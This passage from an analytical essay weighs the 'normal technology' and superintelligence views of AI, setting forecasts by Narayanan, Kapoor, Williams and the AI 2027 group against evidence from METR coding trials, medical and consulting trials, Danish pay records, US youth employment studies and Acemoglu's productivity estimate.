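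Narayanan had also argued that AI has exhausted what it can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption would slow invention too. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence against this in fields where a computer can check the answer, since developers got them without mass adoption. His argument is more plausible for work that depends on judgement, where METR found models much weaker.

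Faster research inside a few companies gives the rest of society better AI to adopt, but it doesn't by itself change the economy. It may eventually produce AI that can do more of the work of adoption. So far, the evidence is much stronger for fast access to AI and faster AI research than for automated adoption or AI-run companies.

### Speed, scale and direction

The philosopher Dan Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He acknowledges how fast AI is improving and doesn't assume that human abilities rest on something no machine could copy, but he is sceptical of what he calls the "superintelligence perspective". This perspective consists of three predictions: within a few years AI will automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, and those systems will transform the world soon afterwards.

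One of Williams's reasons for doubt is that transformations this extraordinary are rare. Suppose someone starts by giving one a 1 in 1,000 chance, then judges the evidence of 2026 to be a hundred times more likely if the transformation is coming than if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to about 9 percent. The transformation is still unlikely, but a government would take a 9 percent chance of a much smaller upheaval very seriously. Williams agrees that no sceptical argument he knows of is decisive, and that this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

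He also points out that each of the three predictions combines a direction with a speed and a scale. The best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual than proponents expect. They do not show that the direction is wrong. This matters in practice because if proponents expect a change in three years and are too optimistic by a factor of five, it will arrive in fifteen, while most of today's workers are still working.

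Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion fits this description, but they also dispute part of the direction. They call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, because they think most tasks are unlike chess, where computation alone gives a machine a decisive advantage. AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that more kinds of work resemble chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Their argument about diffusion doesn't depend on superintelligence being incoherent or impossible.

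### What each side expects

*AI 2027* asks what the world will look like in 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think detailed scenarios make sense only within their opponents' worldview. The left column of the table gives their expectations, and the right column gives those of people who hold the superintelligence view.

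| Subject | Normal technology | Superintelligence perspective |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI helps, but outside limits prevent a runaway | Jack Clark of Anthropic: 60 percent chance of self-improving AI by 2028 |
| Office work | People increasingly direct and check AI | *AI 2027* group: 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 of AI able to automate all of it |
| Economy | Large effects, spread over decades | Growth without historical precedent soon after superintelligence |
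| Forecasting elections and similar events | No meaningful advantage over trained teams of people | AI far better than the best people |

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is already close to being tested. By July 2026, the best AI agents were about as accurate as skilled human forecasters, and a clear lead for AI would prove the prediction wrong.

In an October episode of The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), Narayanan again presented AI as similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that people can learn from them. Lee Vinsel, who coined "criti-hype", told a conference of historians that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", according to How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026), the AI researcher Lambert thinks the AI revolution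 could take a century. He argues that AI has given most people few tangible new goods and that society now resists change more than in earlier periods.

The only real disagreement left, according to theahura, is whether AI will be able to do everything better than people can. If it will, he thinks it almost follows that no jobs will remain. But this overlooks that people may keep some jobs because the law requires a human or because customers want one. In his slides, Narayanan gives the example of radiology, where official projections show employment growing for decades, although nobody has identified an ability in which radiologists still beat AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

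An uneventful 2027 would count against the *AI 2027* group's dates, but it would not show that diffusion is slow if AI still couldn't do most office work. The two views differ most clearly about what happens once AI can do that work. Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about diffusion if employers then replace most of their office staff within a year or two, and their opponents are wrong if most of those people still have similar jobs after such AI has been cheap and available for five years. A case in which governments deliberately slowed adoption would be harder to judge, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction.

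## What trials and economic data show so far

By late 2026, AI was clearly speeding up many tasks and had possibly reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs. Its effect on whole economies was still too small or too recent to separate from other influences. Randomised trials are the best-controlled evidence, but they cover small groups and short tasks. Payroll records cover millions of people but rarely show why a number changed, and national statistics reveal even less about causes.

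### Coding with and without AI

In a randomised trial, chance decides who uses AI, so other differences between users and non-users should roughly cancel out. Early trials of coding tools showed large gains, but often on artificial tasks. The biggest gain, a 56 percent speed-up, was in a trial where developers wrote a very basic web server, and the AI models' training data probably contained many examples of that task.

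In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI on real work for METR. They recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 tasks in software they already helped maintain. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

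The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. It increased their time by 19 percent, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent, and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

The slowdown applies to a narrow case, in which developers worked on huge programs they already knew well. They had little to gain from an assistant that didn't know the code, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same developers. The developers' misjudgement matters more widely because much of the evidence on AI and productivity consists of people's own estimates. For example, *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* (VibecodedThis) cites a METR survey from early 2026 in which technical workers said AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as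 valuable. They may be right, but the 2025 developers were also sure that AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust the trial's results.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
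|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and the sample was probably missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

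A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25 percent. If the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 8 percent.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much. Other accounts were more definite. Moon (2026), in *METR's February 2026 Update*, wrote that developers were still 19 percent slower. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, called the result for the original developers essentially unchanged, although it had moved from +19 to −18 percent. Others reported an 18 percent productivity boost, a claim Bowley corrected in *METR’s developer productivity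 research*.

Developers' refusals to work without AI are ambiguous too. An article in The Next Web treats them as a sign of dependency that "has outpaced the evidence", whereas METR thinks they mainly reflect high expectations of AI. Turning down $50 an hour is better evidence of a preference than a survey answer, but developers might prefer working with AI because it is more pleasant, even if it isn't faster.

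METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. They had eight hours of active working time to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered a single task that a computer could score. It had no group without AI, so it measures the gain from changing models but not how much either model helps. But if changing models can make that much difference, a trial of early-2025 models is a poor guide to how much AI helps in late 2026.

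### Doctors and consultants

Trials in other occupations are mostly older. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype*, a briefing for policymakers, collects several that used AI from 2024 or earlier.

In one trial, doctors diagnosing patients from written case reports were right 74 percent of the time without AI and 76 percent with it, while the AI alone scored 90 percent. The doctors had a good tool but evidently did not know when to trust it. This result supports the view that organisations and habits slow the spread of AI, because a better model would not have fixed the problem.

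AI did better in a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, where it sorted scans by risk so that radiologists could read most of them once instead of twice. The radiologists found 29 percent more cancers with no increase in false alarms, and their workload fell. This evidence is unusually strong because it comes from ordinary patients in a working screening programme. The hospitals also changed who read which scan, instead of just adding AI to the existing routine. Finding more cancers does not by itself show that more women survive, which takes years to establish.

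In a third trial, management consultants with GPT-4 completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated 40 percent better. But on a problem the researchers had chosen to be just beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

Trials like these take a year or more to run and publish, so the models they test are always old by the time the results appear. They also tend to measure tasks that someone can finish in an afternoon. CFG's briefing cites another striking result, on AI in materials research, from a paper that MIT has since disowned.

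### More code, but not much more software

Writing code is only part of producing the finished software a company sells. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 using records of code, projects and meetings. They compared the changes at each company after it adopted AI tools with changes at companies that adopted them later or not at all.

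After companies adopted AI agents, their developers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pieces of work for review. The number of finished jobs and projects did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for changes. *Vibe Coding* describes the same pattern in data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros. Review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than individual output.

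Agents may still be useful to these companies. If writing code is a third of the work and becomes 30 percent faster, finished output should rise by only about 8 percent, an increase Chen and Stratton could not rule out. They also found no significant effect on jobs. For agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in companies' total employment, but among engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent, so a serious loss of engineering jobs remains possible.

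Companies choose when to adopt AI, so the comparison is valid only if early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in the same way. The data also end in March 2026, before the latest models came out. Better models might write code that needs less checking or do some of the reviewing, which could quickly ease the bottleneck.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about AI use to official monthly records of pay and hours for 25,000 workers in Denmark. The workers were in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, such as software development, marketing and teaching. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours, for individuals or for workplaces, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent.

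Many Danish workers used AI chatbots. In a 2026 summary, Humlum and Vestergaard report that 43 percent of workers had employers who encouraged chatbot use, while 6 percent had employers who banned it. Even where employers did nothing, 41 percent of workers used chatbots. In the most supportive workplaces, 93 percent did, and almost one user in five saved more than an hour on each day of use. Most users (85 percent) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Some moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect average earnings. People who switch jobs may also be more ambitious to begin with.

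This is good evidence that chatbots had not changed pay in these occupations by December 2024, when the records end. It provides little information about agents, which hardly anyone used at work by then. Employers tend to adjust pay only about once a year, and saved time can't raise wages until it produces something the employer values. Comparing users with non-users can also miss an effect that both groups share, such as fewer openings across an occupation.

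### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most disputed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, compared with less exposed ones. Thompson, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, wrote that he had considered the question "well and truly settled" in AI's favour before the study made him reconsider.

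In August 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* extended the three economists' data to June. The gap had widened from 15 to 19 percent in about a year. This figure is relative, so if employment of young people rose from 100 to 110 in less exposed jobs and fell from 100 to 89 in exposed ones, the gap would be 19 percent, although employment in exposed jobs would have fallen by 11 percent. Most of the change came from companies hiring fewer young people; they were not dismissing more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there were no widespread job losses linked to AI.

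In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) reject AI as the main cause of the decline. They point out that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. The US Federal Reserve had just begun its fastest series of interest-rate rises in forty years, and many exposed jobs are in industries sensitive to borrowing costs. Advertisements for junior and senior positions then fell roughly in parallel. Google sells AI and benefits if people worry less about it, but anyone can check the dates of the peak and the rate rises.

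They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like discrimination against the young. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and nobody was hired or fired for a year, the 22-to-25 group would shrink by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would age out and nobody would join. Every older group would stay the same size because younger colleagues would move into it.

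The argument about timing works well for the first months but less well for 2026. Almost half of the decline among young programmers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, when companies could hardly have reorganised around a chatbot. But by June 2026, nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared had grown out of the age group, so a hiring freeze in 2022 can't explain the present gap unless companies kept hiring unusually few young people. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that interest rates affect employment in general but doubt that they explain why entry-level hiring fell more in exposed jobs. The gap kept widening well after rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology companies and account for remote work.

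The August version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that the gap shrinks after accounting for education, that some of the differences began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The paper describes its findings as descriptive and does not claim to measure what AI caused. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers, a difference that is harder to explain by interest rates alone.

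Other researchers have looked for the same effect elsewhere, with mixed results.

- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used an official household survey. Unemployment among recent American graduates did not jump in summer 2026, even after they added people who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.
- In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at companies that used AI heavily was much like that at other companies.
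- Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found slower wage growth in exposed jobs but no effect on employment, the reverse of the Stanford pattern.

The first result is compatible with the ADP study, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is counted as employed in one set of statistics and is missing from the exposed occupation in the other. The wage result is less convincing because it is strongest for low-paid service workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic and might have slowed without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also saw declines in early-career jobs in Denmark, but the firms that had adopted AI did not drive them.

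The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that young people always suffer when companies do little hiring or firing. According to CIO Dive, New York Fed researchers suggest that remote work may also be a factor. The ADP study is still the best evidence that AI has begun to affect employment, but AI may well account for only part of the 19 percent.

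### Jobs that nobody advertised

If companies respond to AI by not hiring, layoffs will look normal, so researchers have to estimate how many jobs would otherwise exist. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, did this with RAISE US in a November 2026 report. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) gives the report's main figures. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

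The fall of 700,000 was measured, but the gap of 1.5 million depends on the trend assumed. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, the gap shrinks to less than 400,000. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's own chief economist, Levanon, gives a figure twice as large as the institute's. He extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and apparently counted a somewhat different group of industries. The report also names high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes, so even a correct estimate of the gap would not measure jobs lost to AI.

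SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) discusses a survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion. Three percent of the roughly 160 million American workers would be almost five million people, but the figure rests on fewer than 40 answers, from people who may not know why they lost their job. The survey also can't count jobs that companies never advertised.

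### National totals

Estimates of AI use vary widely because they measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a survey in which 46 percent of American adults used language models at work by mid-2025. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite official figures showing that only 12 percent of large businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the third quarter of that year. Both can be accurate, since an employee who asks a chatbot to improve an e-mail counts in the first figure but probably not in the second.

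Revenue has grown faster than use. OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in $100 billion a year at their current rate. That equals about 0.3 percent of American GDP, though many of their customers are abroad. Spending on AI is a cost to the companies that buy it, and it raises their productivity only if they produce enough in return.

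Revenue also misses most of the value of free services. According to Børsen's *Chat GPT har tjent 1 mia. dollar fra reklamer* (2026), ChatGPT's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users a year earlier, so advertisers were paying less than $1.50 a year per user. If those users would pay an average of $5 a month to keep it, it would be worth $42 billion a year to them, and hardly any of that appears in GDP.

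American output per hour grew 2 to 3 percent in both 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2019. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports Levanon's argument that white-collar industries are driving the faster growth. These industries produce more than 40 percent of American GDP, and their output has kept growing even though their employment has fallen 1.9 percent since November 2022. AI could be the reason, but companies that overhired during the pandemic could also have cut staff without losing output.

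AI use seems too low to explain all of the faster productivity growth. By the end of 2025, workers used AI for about 5.7 percent of their tasks. If AI made that work 25 percent more productive, as Narayanan's figures imply, total productivity would be about 1.4 percent higher. Two years of growth one percentage point above normal would add about 2 percent, and much of that extra growth came before AI use reached 5.7 percent.

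### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known sceptical forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy that AI would affect by the average saving:

1. AI can affect tasks that make up about 20 percent of the economy.
2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of these within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of the economy.
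3. AI will reduce labour costs for these tasks by 27 percent. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total saving is about 14.4 percent.
4. Productivity therefore rises by 4.6 percent × 14.4 percent, or 0.66 percent, over the whole ten years.

The table compares this with faster growth and with the 20 percent a year that Nordhaus used to define an economic singularity. It assumes that hours worked stay the same. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which measures output relative to capital as well as labour, but the difference is too small to matter here.

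| Scenario | Growth per year | Output per hour after ten years (now = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of 2005 to 2019 | 1.5% | 116 |
| Same, plus Acemoglu's AI effect | 1.57% | 117 |
| Same, plus one percentage point | 2.5% | 128 |
| Nordhaus's threshold | 20% | 619 |

Nobody could confirm Acemoglu's forecast from national statistics, because 0.07 percentage points a year is much smaller than the usual revisions to the figures. The forecast of explosive growth is far easier to test, since a single year of 20 percent growth would be unmistakable, and nothing like that has happened.

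Acemoglu's estimate of the share of work AI will affect already looks too low. He expected AI to affect 4.6 percent of the economy after ten years, but in a survey, workers were using it for 5.7 percent of their tasks by the end of 2025. At his estimated saving of 14.4 percent, that much use would raise productivity by 0.8 percent, more than he predicted for the full ten years. The two shares are not quite comparable, because he weighted tasks by economic value and the survey counted any help from AI.

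The saving Acemoglu assumed could be too low or too high. He took it from early trials of AI in writing and customer support, and models have improved greatly since. But Chen and Stratton found that a 30 percent gain in coding may add little to finished software. Acemoglu's method also leaves out scientific discoveries and new products, where many proponents expect the largest gains. His estimate is probably too low, perhaps by several times, but it would have to be too low by a factor of several hundred for growth to reach 20 percent a year.

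### Failure or early stage

People can interpret the Danish result in opposing ways, as with much of this evidence. A critic can say that the promised revolution did not happen, because two years of heavy chatbot use left pay and hours unchanged. Humlum and Vestergaard think the same data show an early stage, in which companies reorganise work before pay changes. CFG similarly expected a transformation "within years rather than decades" despite AI's limited use at the time. The productivity J-curve and the slow spread of electric motors make the early-stage interpretation reasonable, but without a deadline, people can use it to explain away any disappointing result.

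General-purpose microchips went on sale about 25 years before the productivity boom of the late 1990s. The same delay after ChatGPT would last until the late 2040s. Waiting that long for productivity gains would be consistent with a forecast that AI will spread slowly, but not with a forecast that it will transform the economy within a few years.

Software should be one of the first industries to show a result from AI. Developers have the most practice with it, no licensing rules restrict them, and they can test much of their work immediately. Companies that adopted agents in 2025 will have used them for three years by 2028. If they are still not finishing measurably more software than similar companies without agents, it will be hard to argue that they just need more time. Pay records for the Danish occupations through the end of 2028 would cover six years since ChatGPT's release and several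 years of agents.

In May 2025, Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes an Anthropic scenario in which a fifth of white-collar jobs disappear in four years. By the Burning Glass count, that would be about 6.4 million jobs, or 133,000 a month. Since April 2023, the United States has lost about 16,000 such jobs a month from all causes, so the pace would have to increase about eightfold. Losses could start slowly and then speed up, but if the pace has hardly changed by the end of 2028, nearly all the losses in the scenario would have to occur in under two years.

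Sceptics can plausibly attribute weak hiring in 2023 to interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom, but these explanations become less plausible every year. If companies start hiring freely again and young people in jobs exposed to AI still fall further behind, AI will be the most likely explanation.
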